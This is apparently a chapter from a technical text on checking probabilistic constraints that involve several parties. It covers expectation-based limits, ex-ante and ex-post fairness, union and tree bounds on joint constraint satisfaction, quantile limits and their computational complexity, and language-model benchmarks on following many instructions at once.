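A shared limit is easier to check if it only has to hold on average, because the expected total is always the sum of the parties' expected values, however their numbers are related. For the override limit, one analyst can compute A's expected number, another can compute B's, and someone can add them. De Nijs and colleagues call a limit soft if it must hold in expectation and hard if it must hold in every case. They consider soft limits reasonable for an advertising budget that is renewed many times, or for a power line that may briefly run slightly too hot.

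The soft limit is much weaker than the hard one. Under both the seesaw and the lockstep policy, each party triggers 4.5 overrides on average, so the expected total is 9 and both policies meet the soft limit. The lockstep policy still triggers 14 overrides in half of its runs.

Many other comparisons between parties also depend on only one number per party. The following table compares two policies that serve A and B with different probabilities. The weighted sum counts B twice, for instance because B sends twice as many requests.

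| Constraint | Even policy: A 0.97, B 0.95 | Uneven policy: A 0.99, B 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Each probability is at least 0.90 | pass | pass |
| The difference is at most 0.05 | 0.02, pass | 0.09, fail |
| The smaller is at least 0.95 times the larger | 0.98, pass | 0.91, fail |
| A + 2B is at least 2.80 | 2.87, pass | 2.79, fail |
| The product is at least 0.90 | 0.92, pass | 0.89, fail |

The pass/fail results at 0.90 aren't enough to decide the last four constraints, but the two probabilities are, as with the earlier requirement to serve A at least as often as B. The analysts compute each probability once and the rest is arithmetic, so the total work is still a sum of separate computations. This also holds for many parties. With 100 parties there are 4,950 pairs, but checking a limit on all the differences only requires finding the largest and smallest of the 100 probabilities.

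A constraint on the worst-off party is an exception, because separate verdicts for each party are enough to check it. The smallest probability is at least 0.90 exactly when every party's probability is. If the worst-off party must do at least as well as the worst-off party did under an older policy, someone first has to compute the smallest probability under the older policy, which then becomes the threshold for every party.

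Comparing two probabilities is more sensitive to estimation errors than checking one against a threshold. If each probability is accurate to within 0.01, their difference is accurate only to within 0.02. Estimates of 0.97 and 0.93 then give a difference between 0.02 and 0.06, so the result of checking it against a limit of 0.05 is "unknown". Ratios of small numbers are even more sensitive. If A's requests fail with probability 0.02 and B's with probability 0.03, and each estimate may be off by 0.005, the ratio of the smaller to the larger could be anything from 0.43 to 1.

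The environment must also have no choices left. Otherwise, as with the outside service, separate results don't show which values occur together, so the analyst has to study the difference directly.

### Agreeing on an interval in advance

If the parties are unwilling to publish their probabilities, they can agree on an interval before the checks, for example from 0.92 to 0.97. Each analyst then reports only whether their probability lies in this interval. If both do, the probabilities differ by at most 0.05. This turns a limit on the difference into two separate pass/fail checks.

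An agreed interval also rejects many policies that meet the limit. Both scheduler policies from the first example serve A and B with probability 0.90 each, so the difference is zero, but they fail both checks. The pairs of probabilities that differ by at most 0.05 form a band along the diagonal of the unit square, covering 9.75% of the square's area. An agreed interval accepts only one small square within that band, covering 0.25% of the area. The band is not a product of its projections, so no pair of separate pass/fail checks can match it exactly.

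Trying many intervals recovers most of what is lost. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses this method to search for a classifier, such as a program that decides on loans, that treats several groups similarly. For a difference limit of 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.01, it uses 95 overlapping intervals, each 0.06 wide. For each interval, the method looks for the most accurate classifier that keeps every group's rate inside it, then chooses the best of the 95. The result may exceed the limit by up to 0.01. With two fairness measures, the number of searches rises to around 10,000.

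Celis and colleagues need the intervals because a limit on a ratio or difference can make the search mathematically awkward, while fixed bounds for each group are easier to handle. Someone checking a fixed policy doesn't need them and can subtract one number from the other. Trying all the intervals would not protect the parties' privacy either, because the list of intervals that contain a probability reveals it to about two decimal places.

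The method also covers rates that are ratios of two probabilities, such as the share of a group's rejected applications that should have been accepted. For a fixed policy, the analyst computes the probability that an application from each group is wrongly rejected and divides it by the probability that it is rejected at all. This doubles the number of calculations, but the total work is still additive.

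### Fairness before and after the outcome

The product of the parties' probabilities of being served is a common way to reward both high and equal service. For the same total, it is largest when the probabilities are equal. Under both scheduler policies the product is 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. The policies differ if each party instead scores 1 on runs where the scheduler serves it and 0 on the others, and the scores are multiplied before averaging. This product is 1 only on runs where the scheduler serves both parties, so its expected value is 0.90 under Policy 1 and 0.80 under Policy 2.

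The table shows the same contrast for other comparisons of these scores.

| Measure | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the expected scores | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Expected product of the scores | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Smaller of the expected scores | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Expected value of the smaller score | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Difference between the expected scores | 0 | 0 |
| Expected difference between the scores | 0 | 0.20 |
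| Sum of the expected scores | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Expected sum of the scores | 1.80 | 1.80 |

A separate number for each party is enough for measures that average over runs first and then compare the parties. Among measures that compare the parties on each run and then average, separate numbers are enough only for the sum. The others need a check that uses both parties' results from the same run.

Researchers who study fair division call these two views ex-ante and ex-post. *On picking sequences for chores* (2022) defines ex-ante fairness as a property of all the allocations the procedure might produce, and ex-post fairness as a property of the final allocation, however it came about. If two people toss a coin for one concert ticket, the procedure is fair ex-ante, but the result is not fair ex-post.

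Ex-post fairness has a weak form, which concerns an average over outcomes, and a strong form, which requires fairness in every realised outcome. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026), on where to place a facility that several people have to reach, compares the largest expected cost with the expected value of the largest cost. It notes that the second measure is still an average and does not require fairness in every outcome. For the scheduler, the strong form would be "no run serves exactly one party", a linear-time constraint on both parties that Policy 1 satisfies and Policy 2 does not.

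Neither view is enough to decide which policy is better. Policy 1 treats the parties equally on every run but serves neither on a tenth of them, while Policy 2 always serves at least one. Some fair-division methods therefore combine an exact ex-ante guarantee with a relaxed ex-post one. Such a requirement joins two constraints with "and", so one analyst can check the ex-ante part from the separate numbers while another checks the ex-post part on a product.

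The difference also matters for policy design. *Fair Dynamic Rationing* (2021) studies how to ration a limited supply when demand is uncertain. Ex-ante fairness depends only on how well each agent does on average, so the problem reduces to a separate problem for each agent, and the best possible guarantee does not depend on the number of agents, as it does for ex-post fairness. In *Fair Prophets* (2026), a policy has to divide a budget among agents whose values it learns one after another. For ex-ante fairness it only has to balance averages, but ex-post fairness also depends on how much of the budget is left when the later values arrive.

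Some parties will want fairness during the run as well as at the end. *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023) distinguishes long-term fairness, which applies only to the final result, from anytime fairness, which applies at every step. In its example of handing out doughnuts to three people, who should get the next doughnut depends on who got the earlier ones, so the check needs a monitor that records past allocations.

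Suppose nobody may ever be more than one doughnut ahead of anybody else. Each person's own count can be any number, so the constraint does not split by party. A single monitor for n people has to record who is ahead, which takes 2ⁿ states including "broken". That is 8 states for three people and more than a million for twenty. But the constraint does split by pair, because it holds for the whole group exactly when it holds for every two people. The monitor for one pair needs only four states, for "level", "the first is ahead", "the second is ahead" and "broken". Twenty people form 190 pairs, so the separate monitors have 760 states in total.

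## The probability that all constraints hold together

The scheduler's two policies pass the same separate checks at 0.90, but policy 1 serves both parties on the same run with probability 0.90 and policy 2 with probability 0.80. By the same-results test, the separate numbers don't determine the joint probability, but they do limit it, sometimes tightly enough for a verdict.

### The range that separate results allow

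Let p₁, …, pₙ be the probabilities that the n constraints hold and f₁, …, fₙ the probabilities that they fail, so fᵢ = 1 − pᵢ. The joint probability can't exceed the smallest pᵢ, because a run that satisfies every constraint also satisfies that one. By the union bound, the probability that at least one constraint fails is at most f₁ + … + fₙ. These two facts give the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

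max(0, 1 − (f₁ + … + fₙ)) ≤ Pr(all hold) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

For the scheduler, the bounds on the joint probability are 0.80 and 0.90. Policy 2's joint probability equals the lower bound, and policy 1's equals the upper bound. The separate results are enough for a pass if the parties require a joint probability of 0.80, and enough for a fail if they require 0.95. If the requirement is between 0.80 and 0.90, the verdict is "unknown".

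Twenty constraints that each hold with probability 0.99 may all hold together with any probability from 0.80 to 0.99. Suppose two policies each draw a random whole number from 1 to 100 at the start of a run. The "scattered" policy breaks constraint 1 if it draws 1, constraint 2 if it draws 2, and so on up to 20. The "bundled" policy breaks all twenty constraints if it draws 1 and none otherwise. Under either policy each constraint fails with probability 0.01, but all twenty hold with probability 0.80 under the scattered policy and 0.99 under the bundled one. A policy that tosses a biased coin to choose between the two can reach any value in between.

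If the twenty constraints were independent, they would all hold with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.818. This is close to the bottom of the range, because rare failures seldom occur in the same run by chance. Multiplying the probabilities is justified when the constraints concern parts of the system that share no states and no random events, such as two schedulers on separate machines that never affect each other. If both machines depend on the same power supply, the product may be wrong.

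The bounds also hold when the environment still has choices, with each pᵢ defined as the lowest probability of satisfying constraint i under any environment behaviour. Whatever the environment does, constraint i fails with probability at most fᵢ, so the union bound still applies. Under the behaviour that is worst for constraint i, the joint probability is at most pᵢ.

### Dividing the allowed failure probability

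Analysts can turn the lower bound into separate checks. Suppose all twenty constraints must hold together with probability at least 0.95, which allows a failure probability of 0.05. Analysts can give each constraint an equal share of 0.0025 and check separately that each holds with probability at least 0.9975. If all twenty checks pass, the probability that at least one constraint fails is at most 20 × 0.0025 = 0.05, so the policy meets the joint requirement. The shares can also be unequal. A constraint that is hard to satisfy could get 0.02, and the other nineteen could divide the remaining 0.03.

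As with the quotas for overrides, the analysts can avoid a bad division by reporting the failure probabilities and adding them up. The errors also add up, so if each of the twenty probabilities is accurate to within 0.001, their sum could be off by as much as 0.02, which is 40% of an allowance of 0.05.

Even the best division rejects some policies that meet the joint requirement. The bundled policy satisfies all twenty constraints with probability 0.99, but its failure probabilities add up to 0.20. Let M be the number of constraints that fail on a run. The sum of the failure probabilities is the expected value of M, and

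f₁ + … + fₙ = Pr(M ≥ 1) × (average of M on runs where M ≥ 1).

So the sum overstates the probability of a failure by a factor equal to the average number of constraints that fail when at least one fails. That factor is 1 for the scattered policy, 20 for the bundled one and 2 for policy 1 of the scheduler, whose failures always affect both parties at once.

With twenty independent constraints that each hold with probability 0.99, the union bound overestimates the probability of any failure by a factor of only 0.20/0.182, or about 1.1. Proving independence would therefore help very little. For a total failure probability of 0.05, it would let each constraint fail with probability 0.00256 instead of 0.0025. The bound is loose mainly when constraints have a common cause of failure.

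### Correcting the sum with pairs

For two constraints, the exact probability that at least one fails is f₁ + f₂ − f₁₂, where f₁₂ is the probability that both fail on the same run. With more constraints, subtracting the joint failure probability of every pair can subtract too much. A run on which exactly three constraints fail is counted three times in the sum of the fᵢ and subtracted three times, once for each pair, so it is left out of the total.

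The statisticians David Hunter, in 1976, and Keith Worsley, in 1982, published a bound that avoids this. Draw each constraint as a point, and draw lines between some pairs so that the lines connect all the points without forming a closed loop. Such a drawing is called a tree. Then

Pr(at least one fails) ≤ (sum of all fᵢ) − (sum of fᵢⱼ over the pairs joined by a line).

The proof works by counting how often each run appears on the right-hand side. A run on which m constraints fail, with m at least 1, appears m times in the first sum. The lines among the m corresponding points form no loop, so there are at most m − 1 of them, and the second sum removes the run at most m − 1 times. Every run with a failure therefore counts at least once, and runs without failures don't count.

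A tree on twenty points has 19 lines, so the bound needs 19 extra checks, each on a product with two monitors. Any tree gives a valid bound. Finding the best one requires all 190 pair probabilities. An analyst could then add lines in order, starting with the pair that fails together most often and skipping any line that closes a loop. Choosing the lines by guessing which constraints depend on the same thing usually takes less computation.

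For example, suppose the twenty constraints fall into four groups of five, and each group depends on one outside service. Each service is down with probability 0.01, and when it is down, all five constraints in its group fail. Connecting a group takes four lines, so the tree has 16 lines within groups, and each subtracts 0.01 from the bound. The bound on the failure probability drops from 0.20 to 0.04, which is enough to show that the policy meets a joint requirement of 0.95. The plain sum could not show this. If the twenty constraints were independent, each pair would fail together with probability only 0.0001, and the best tree bound would be 0.1981 instead of 0.20.

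Pair probabilities don't determine the probability that all constraints hold together either. Each of the two policies below has four equally likely outcomes and is checked against three constraints, A, B and C.

| | Even policy | Odd policy |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints that fail in the four outcomes | none; A and B; A and C; B and C | only A; only B; only C; all three |
| Probability that a given constraint fails | 0.50 | 0.50 |
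| Probability that a given pair fails together | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Probability that all three hold | 0.25 | 0 |

By the same-results test, the single and pair probabilities are not enough to determine whether all three constraints ever hold together. The example extends to n constraints. One policy always breaks an even number of them and another always breaks an odd number, with all such outcomes equally likely for each policy. The two policies have the same probabilities for every group of up to n − 1 constraints, but only the even policy ever satisfies all n.

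### Running all the monitors together

For an exact answer, the analyst combines the chain with all the monitors in one product and calculates the probability that no constraint fails. In the three-state chain, the system receives a request, usually checks permission, and then executes the request or sends it back for more detail. The constraint that the system never executes a request before checking permission holds with probability 0.95. A second constraint, that the system never sends the request back, holds with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.81. Both hold only if the system goes from "arrival" to "check" and then straight to "execute", which has probability 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. Multiplying the separate probabilities would give about 0.77. A system that skips the check has no chance to send the request back, so no run breaks both constraints and the exact value equals the Fréchet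 lower bound, 0.95 + 0.81 − 1.

The combined product can grow exponentially with the number of constraints, but the analyst can reduce it. Once a run violates one safety constraint, it can no longer satisfy the whole list, so all combinations that include a broken monitor can be merged into a single state. Ten monitors with four states each, including one "broken" state, then have 3¹⁰ + 1 = 59,050 combinations instead of 4¹⁰, or about a million. Constraints that hold with probability 1 need no monitor, so if the separate checks show that 92 of 100 constraints do, the product needs only eight monitors.

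Runs end up in certain groups of states, and for constraints such as "every request eventually gets an answer", the analyst again sorts these groups into good and bad. A group is good for the whole list if, for each such constraint, it contains a state in which that constraint's monitor shows "clear". The state can differ between constraints, because a run that ends up in the group keeps returning to all of its states.

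### Why no fast general method should be expected

The satisfiability problem, which also makes prime automata hard to recognise, is a special case of calculating joint probabilities. Given a formula, which is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method works for all formulas.

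Given a formula with n variables, we can build a chain with a starting state and two states for each variable, "xᵢ is true" and "xᵢ is false". For each variable in order, the chain moves to one of the two states with probability 1/2 each, and it stays in the last state it reaches. The chain has only 2n + 1 states, and all 2ⁿ truth assignments are equally likely. Each clause becomes one constraint, which requires the run to visit a state that makes the clause true. The constraint's monitor has two states, "not yet true" and "true".

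Each separate check is trivial. A clause with three different variables is false for exactly one of the eight ways to choose them, so the constraint holds with probability 7/8. The joint probability is

(number of choices that make every clause true) / 2ⁿ,

which is above zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A fast method for deciding whether joint probabilities are positive would therefore be a fast method for satisfiability. Calculating the joint probability exactly is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a formula, which is probably harder still.

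The separate probabilities don't determine the joint probability. For example, eight clauses on three variables can cover every combination of "xᵢ" and "not xᵢ". Each clause holds with probability 7/8, but every choice of the variables makes exactly one of them false, so the joint probability is 0. Eight clauses that share no variables also hold with probability 7/8 each, and their joint probability is (7/8)⁸, or about 0.34.

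Deciding whether the joint probability exceeds a nonzero threshold is also hard. Suppose that with probability 0.9 the chain goes to a state that satisfies every constraint, and otherwise it picks the variables as before. The joint probability then exceeds 0.9 exactly when the formula is satisfiable, but the excess may be tiny. The proof relies on such cases, where the joint probability is extremely close to the threshold and simulation fails. Simulation is still useful for estimating the probability. If a finite run settles all the constraints, about 18,400 simulated runs estimate their joint probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many constraints there are.

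Many lists of constraints are much easier to check than the worst case. Suppose there are 1,000 variables and each clause involves three neighbouring ones. After the chain has chosen a variable, at most two clauses have started but not finished. Either every earlier clause is true or the run is in the merged "broken" state. The product therefore has at most eight states for each variable, or about 8,000, even though there are 998 monitors. The work grows quickly only when many constraints stay undecided at the same time.

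### At least k of the constraints

Sometimes it is enough for most of the constraints to hold. The separate probabilities determine the expected number of failures, but not the probability of two or more, or the median or any other quantile of the number of failures.

Suppose at least 19 of the twenty constraints, each of which holds with probability 0.99, must hold on the same run. The expected number of failures is 0.20, so two or more constraints fail with probability at most 0.20/2 = 0.10, because otherwise the expected number would exceed 0.20. At least 19 therefore hold with probability at least 0.90. A policy reaches this lower bound if the constraints fail in ten separate pairs, each pair fails with probability 0.01, and no two pairs fail on the same run. The scattered policy is the worst possible one when all twenty must hold, but it is the best possible one here because at least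 19 constraints always hold. If the constraints are independent, at least 19 hold with probability 0.983.

Computing the exact probability that at least k of the n constraints hold also uses all the monitors together. If the run settles the constraints one after another, the computation can keep a count of failures instead of each settled constraint's result. No fast method works for every case, because the case k = n is the joint probability, which has no such method either.

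### Measurements on language models

Several research groups have measured how often language models satisfy many constraints at once. They gave a model a set of prompts and used programs to test its answers, without building a chain or proving anything. Their figures are therefore shares of prompts and could differ on other prompts.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on prompts with one to twelve constraints. The 36 types of constraint include writing an exact number of sentences, avoiding a particular letter and putting sentences in alphabetical order. The table shows, for some of the models, how many individual constraints they met and how many prompts they answered without breaking any.

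| Model | Constraints met | Prompts with all constraints met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 64.2% |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 67.0% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.6% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1% | 39.4% |

Llama 3.1 405B met more individual constraints than Gemini 3.1 Pro but fully satisfied less than a third as many prompts. Llama's failures were spread over many prompts, while Gemini's were concentrated in fewer. Vasileva traces this concentration to formatting. The prompts asked for the final answer between two tags, and when the tags were missing, the program scored the whole reply, including any reasoning. Gemini used the tags in only 46.9% of its replies. Those replies tended to pass every constraint, while the rest tended to fail many at once.

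A prompt with twelve constraints also seems to count twelve times in the first column and once in the second. Models meet a smaller share of the constraints on long lists, so the extra weight lowers the first column and makes the gaps look smaller than they are.

### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent, so the chance of meeting all the constraints is roughly the product of the separate pass rates. Vasileva bases this on an average correlation of only 0.067 between two constraints on the same prompt, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means they always pass or fail together. The strongest correlations, around 0.5, are between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences breaks every constraint that sets that number.

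However, the product underestimates the headline result by a factor of about 75. On prompts with eight constraints, the models met 40.7% of the individual constraints and satisfied all eight on 5.7% of the prompts, but 0.407⁸ is less than 0.1%.

Part of the difference comes from averaging over models. If one model always met every constraint and another never met any, together they would meet 50% of the constraints and fully satisfy 50% of the prompts, although 0.5⁸ is only 0.4%. The same effect occurs here on a smaller scale. With eight constraints, GPT-5.5 met 80.2% of them, and 0.802⁸ is about 17%. For most of the other models, this calculation gives well below 1%. Averaging the results over all 15 models gives about 1.5%, much closer to 5.7% but still far below it.

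Averaging over types of constraint has a different effect. Avoiding one particular word is easy, while writing an exact number of characters is very hard. If each prompt drew its types at random and independently, the average of the products would equal the product of the averages, so the mixture of types would not explain any gap between them. If the eight types had to be different, the average of the products would be slightly lower than the product of the averages. But the prompts are not a random draw, because a program rejects combinations that can't all be met, which removes about 82% of combinations of eight constraints. Types that fit together therefore appear together more often, and this may make some prompts much easier than others.

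Even without averaging over models, a single model can meet all constraints together more often than the product of its per-constraint rates. On prompts with six constraints, GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of the constraints. The product is 0.858⁶, or about 40%, but it met all six on at least half of the prompts. On prompts with five constraints, the product for Claude 4.7 Opus is 33%, and it also met all five on at least half.

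Weak correlations between pairs of constraints can have a large effect on the probability that all eight hold. Suppose the eight constraints in a prompt have the same pass rate, but this rate varies between prompts because some are harder than others. If the rates follow a beta distribution (a standard distribution for numbers between 0 and 1) with an average of 0.407, and vary enough to give a correlation of 0.067, all eight constraints hold on about 0.5% of prompts, more than six times the product.

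An experiment with retries supports the idea that some prompts are harder than others. Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt met all the constraints. If attempts were independent, the largest rise in the share of satisfied prompts would have been 51 to 54 percentage points. The largest actual rise was 22 to 24 points, because the models often failed the same prompt all five times.

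Vasileva also reports that the models beat a prediction based on independence by 26.4 points on prompts with a single constraint. Dependence requires at least two constraints, so this difference must come from the prediction itself. The prediction probably uses pass rates averaged over prompts with up to twelve constraints, which are lower than the rates for single-constraint prompts. The reported differences for prompts with few constraints are therefore not a good measure of dependence.

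*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of conversations in which users add constraints at different turns, allows a cleaner comparison. Xu and colleagues tested 14 models on 1,245 tasks with one to three constraints that programs can check, and calculated the prediction under independence for each model separately. Every model did better than predicted, by an average of 3.0 percentage points with two constraints and 6.0 with three. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro met 60.5% of the constraints on tasks with three. If the constraints were independent, it would have met all three on about 22% of these tasks, but it did so on 31.6%.

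Xu and colleagues attribute the excess to shared difficulty, meaning that some tasks make all their constraints hard to meet. In this part of the analysis, 36% of the tasks were not solved by any of the 14 models. Task selection may also have contributed, because the researchers kept a task only if a strong model met all its constraints in at least one of eight attempts, which removes tasks whose constraints conflict.

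The same benchmark includes tasks with longer lists of requirements on things like tone and audience, most of which language models judged. On tasks with 10 to 14 requirements, Claude Opus 4.6 met 92.4% of the requirements and satisfied all of them on 55.5% of the tasks, compared with about 40% if failures were independent. Tasks averaged about 0.87 failures, and 44.5% had at least one, so by the formula for M, a task with any failure had about two on average. Adding up the separate failure probabilities would therefore give about twice the actual share of failed tasks.

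### Testing constraints one at a time

All these figures come from prompts that contained the whole list. Testing each constraint in its own prompt can give a very different result, because a language model may behave differently when its instructions change. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on older models in *When Instructions Multiply*, with up to ten instructions for writing tasks and six for programming tasks. They predicted how often a model would follow all the instructions by multiplying its success rates for the individual ones.

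| Task and number of instructions | Average error with rates from separate prompts | Average error with rates from the full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, 5 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Writing, 10 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Programming, 3 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Programming, 6 | 0.31 | 0.01 |

Multiplying the rates measured with the full prompt gives small errors, consistent with the few points that Xu and colleagues found. Multiplying rates measured with separate prompts often gives a useless estimate. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines of code under a length limit in 97% of cases when this was the only instruction, but in only 2% when there were five others. Using separate prompts amounts to checking a different version of the system for each constraint. To get valid separate results, an analyst has to give the model the full list of instructions each time, and may then check the answers one constraint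 at a time.

Constraints elsewhere in the prompt also affect more recent models, though less strongly. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) asked models to write documents in which each section had its own constraints. When they added constraints to other sections, a section's score fell by about 1.5% per step for GPT-5.5 and 5.5% for the smaller GPT-5 nano. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 on these documents, but the paper reports only such averages. If a document has 80 equally weighted constraints, an average of 0.96 could mean that the model satisfies all of them on 96% of documents or on none.

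When a single prompt contains a long list of rules, almost no answers follow all of them. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, between 10 and 160 rules that a program could check. With 80 rules, no model followed all of them in any of its 160 attempts. If failures were independent, a model would have to follow each rule 99.1% of the time to get all 80 right in half of its answers.

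Kutomanov (2026) argues in *Instruction Capacity* that ordinary instructions can't measure such limits well because they apply to the same text and affect each other. Kutomanov instead asked a model to replace certain words in meaningless text, using rules that don't interact. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, could handle about 37 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. If each text required 37 replacements and errors were independent, only about 15% of the texts would be entirely correct.

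Errors in the tests also affect a joint result more than a separate one, because a wrong verdict on any constraint can change the joint result. When Harada and colleagues used programs to check answers to prompts with ten instructions, 21.3% of the answers followed all ten. When they used the language model GPT-4o as the judge instead, the figure was 65.7%. Programs make mistakes too. Vasileva audited an earlier version of the tests and found problems with about 10% of the recorded failures. Most commonly, a model had met a constraint in its answer but then added a note that broke it. For example, a note about avoiding a certain letter contained that letter.

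## Quantile and percentile constraints

A party may want to limit a delay or a cost without forbidding every bad run. For example, it may require that the 95% quantile of its delay is at most 10 minutes. The t-quantile of an outcome X is the smallest value v for which Pr(X ≤ v) ≥ t. Percentiles are quantiles with t written as a percentage.

Analysts can check a list of quantile limits one at a time, even though quantiles don't add up across parties. This works because a limit on one party's quantile can be restated as a threshold constraint.

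### One party's quantile

Let q be the t-quantile of X, and let r be the limit. Then

q ≤ r exactly when Pr(X ≤ r) ≥ t.

If Pr(X ≤ r) ≥ t, then q ≤ r, because q is the smallest value that X stays at or below with probability at least t. Conversely, if q ≤ r, then every run with X ≤ q also has X ≤ r, so Pr(X ≤ r) ≥ Pr(X ≤ q) ≥ t.

The last inequality assumes that the probability reaches t at q itself, not just at every value above q. Ummels and Baier (2013), in *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models*, prove this for costs that accumulate in non-negative steps. Only finitely many possible totals lie below any given number, so some interval just above q contains none, and Pr(X ≤ v) is the same there as at q.

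A list of quantile limits, one per party, is thus a list of threshold constraints, and we can decide it by checking each one separately. Ummels and Baier's example is several programs competing for a shared resource. For each program, they look for the shortest time limit that its wait stays within with probability above 0.9. They took up the topic because operating-system researchers wanted the time limit for a given probability, while model checkers computed the probability for a given time limit.

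*Efficient Quantile Computation in Markov Chains via Counting Problems for Parikh Images* (Haase, Kiefer and Lohrey, 2016) gives an airport example that shows why a party might prefer a quantile to an average. With probability 0.9, a passenger goes through a standard 20-minute security check. Otherwise, the passenger goes through a 15-minute first stage, then any extra screenings of 5 minutes each, then a final 10 minutes. The probability of another screening is 0.2 each time.

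| Time limit | 20 minutes | 25 minutes | 30 minutes | 35 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of finishing within it | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.996 | 0.9992 |

Passengers take 20.6 minutes on average, but the airport can't promise that 99.999% of them finish within 30 minutes. The 95% quantile is 25 minutes, the 99% quantile is 30 and the 99.999% quantile is 50. (The paper gives an average of 21.3 minutes and a 99.996% probability of finishing within 30 minutes, but these figures don't follow from the times and probabilities it describes.)

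### Ties

The 90% quantile in this example is 20 minutes, because exactly 90% of passengers finish within that time. If the share fell to 89.9%, the 90% quantile would jump to 25 minutes. Quantiles can jump like this whenever the probability exactly equals the required level.

Lower limits need particular care at such ties. The correct translation is

q ≥ r exactly when Pr(X < r) < t,

because q is below r exactly when X stays at or below some value smaller than r with probability at least t. Suppose X is 1 or 2 with probability 0.5 each. The median (the 50% quantile) is 1, so the constraint "the median is at least 2" fails. An analyst who translated it as "X is at least 2 with probability at least 0.5" would wrongly pass it. The probability has to be strictly above 0.5.

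*Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses the same distribution to show that simulation can't settle cases that lie exactly on a threshold. No number of sampled runs can rule out that Pr(X ≤ 1) is slightly below 0.5, so the interval for the median always includes 2.

### Counting the cost

To check whether Pr(X ≤ B) ≥ t for a budget B, the analyst can attach a counter with B + 2 states, like the one for the override limit. For a chain with 1,000 states and a budget of 1,000 seconds, the product has about a million states. If the analyst measures time in milliseconds instead, B becomes 1,000,000 and the product has about a billion states, although B is only three digits longer.

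Computers store numbers in binary, where each additional digit doubles the largest budget that fits. The counter grows in proportion to the budget's value, so it can grow exponentially with the length of the constraint. A method whose running time behaves like this is called pseudo-polynomial.

The analyst doesn't have to build the whole product at once. Let x(s, i) be the probability of finishing from state s with a remaining budget of i, and let k(s, s′) be the cost of moving from s to s′. Then

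x(s, i) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′, i − k(s, s′)),

where the sum covers all next states s′, and x is zero when the remaining budget is negative. The analyst can solve these equations for i = 0, then i = 1, and so on, and keep only the most recent results. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes this approach as a series of calls on the small model. Volk and colleagues used Storm in this way to find the best chance of winning the orchard game within k rounds, for every k from 0 to 40.

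This saves memory, but the time still grows with the budget. Ummels and Baier give a shortcut for chains in which every step costs 0 or 1. A run that costs 2r in total must at some point have spent exactly r, so the probabilities for 2r can be computed from those for r. A budget of a million then takes about 20 doublings. If a step costs more than 1, the analyst can replace it with several steps that cost 1 each, but this enlarges the chain, so large individual costs are a bigger problem for this method than large budgets.

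### How hard one check can be

Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, showed that the check is PP-complete when costs and budgets are written in binary and the chain has no cycles, so that no run returns to a state before it ends. PP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which some fast randomised program answers "yes" with probability at least one half exactly when "yes" is correct. That probability may be extremely close to one half, so running the program many times may not reveal the answer. "Complete" means that the problem is, in the worst case, among the hardest in the class.

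To see where the difficulty comes from, consider a system that tosses a fair coin for each of 50 optional purchases. The chain needs only 51 states, but there are 2⁵⁰ possible sets of purchases, and if the prices are large numbers, all the totals can be different. The probability of staying within the budget is

(number of sets that cost at most B) / 2⁵⁰,

so comparing it with a threshold means finding out whether enough sets fit the budget. If no price is above 10, the total is at most 500, and the product has at most 51 × 502 = 25,602 states. Small numbers thus make the problem easy. They don't help in the same way with the joint probability of many constraints, which is hard to calculate even when every monitor has only two states.

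If the chain has cycles, a run can be extremely long, and simulating even one may take exponential time. Haase and Kiefer show that the problem is then at least as hard as PosSLP. PosSLP is the problem of deciding whether a short calculation that starts from 0 and 1 and uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication ends with a positive number. It is hard because the numbers can become enormous. For example, starting with 2 and squaring 30 times gives a number with more than 300 million digits.

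They also show that the problem is in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory, however long it takes. Haase, Kiefer and Lohrey later placed it in the counting hierarchy, a family of classes built up from PP that lies inside PSPACE and is probably smaller. In their proof, the cost and probability of a run depend only on how often it takes each transition, not on the order, so it is enough to count the runs for each combination of transition counts. This can be done with a formula from graph theory.

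These results are about a single constraint. A list of quantile limits may therefore contain several slow checks, but it still splits into one check per limit.

### Finding the quantile itself

The analyst needs only one check to decide whether the policy meets a single limit. The quantile is the smallest budget B with Pr(X ≤ B) ≥ t. This probability never falls as B rises, so the analyst can find the quantile by binary search. Each step checks a budget in the middle of the range and discards the half that can't contain the answer.

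The search needs an upper end, for which Haase and Kiefer give a formula. Suppose the chain has n states, the smallest positive transition probability is p, and no step costs more than k. From any state, the chain can finish within n steps, and it does so with probability at least pⁿ. The probability that it is still running therefore shrinks with every further n steps, and the budget

k · ⌈n · (−ln(1 − t) / pⁿ + 1)⌉

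is always enough, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

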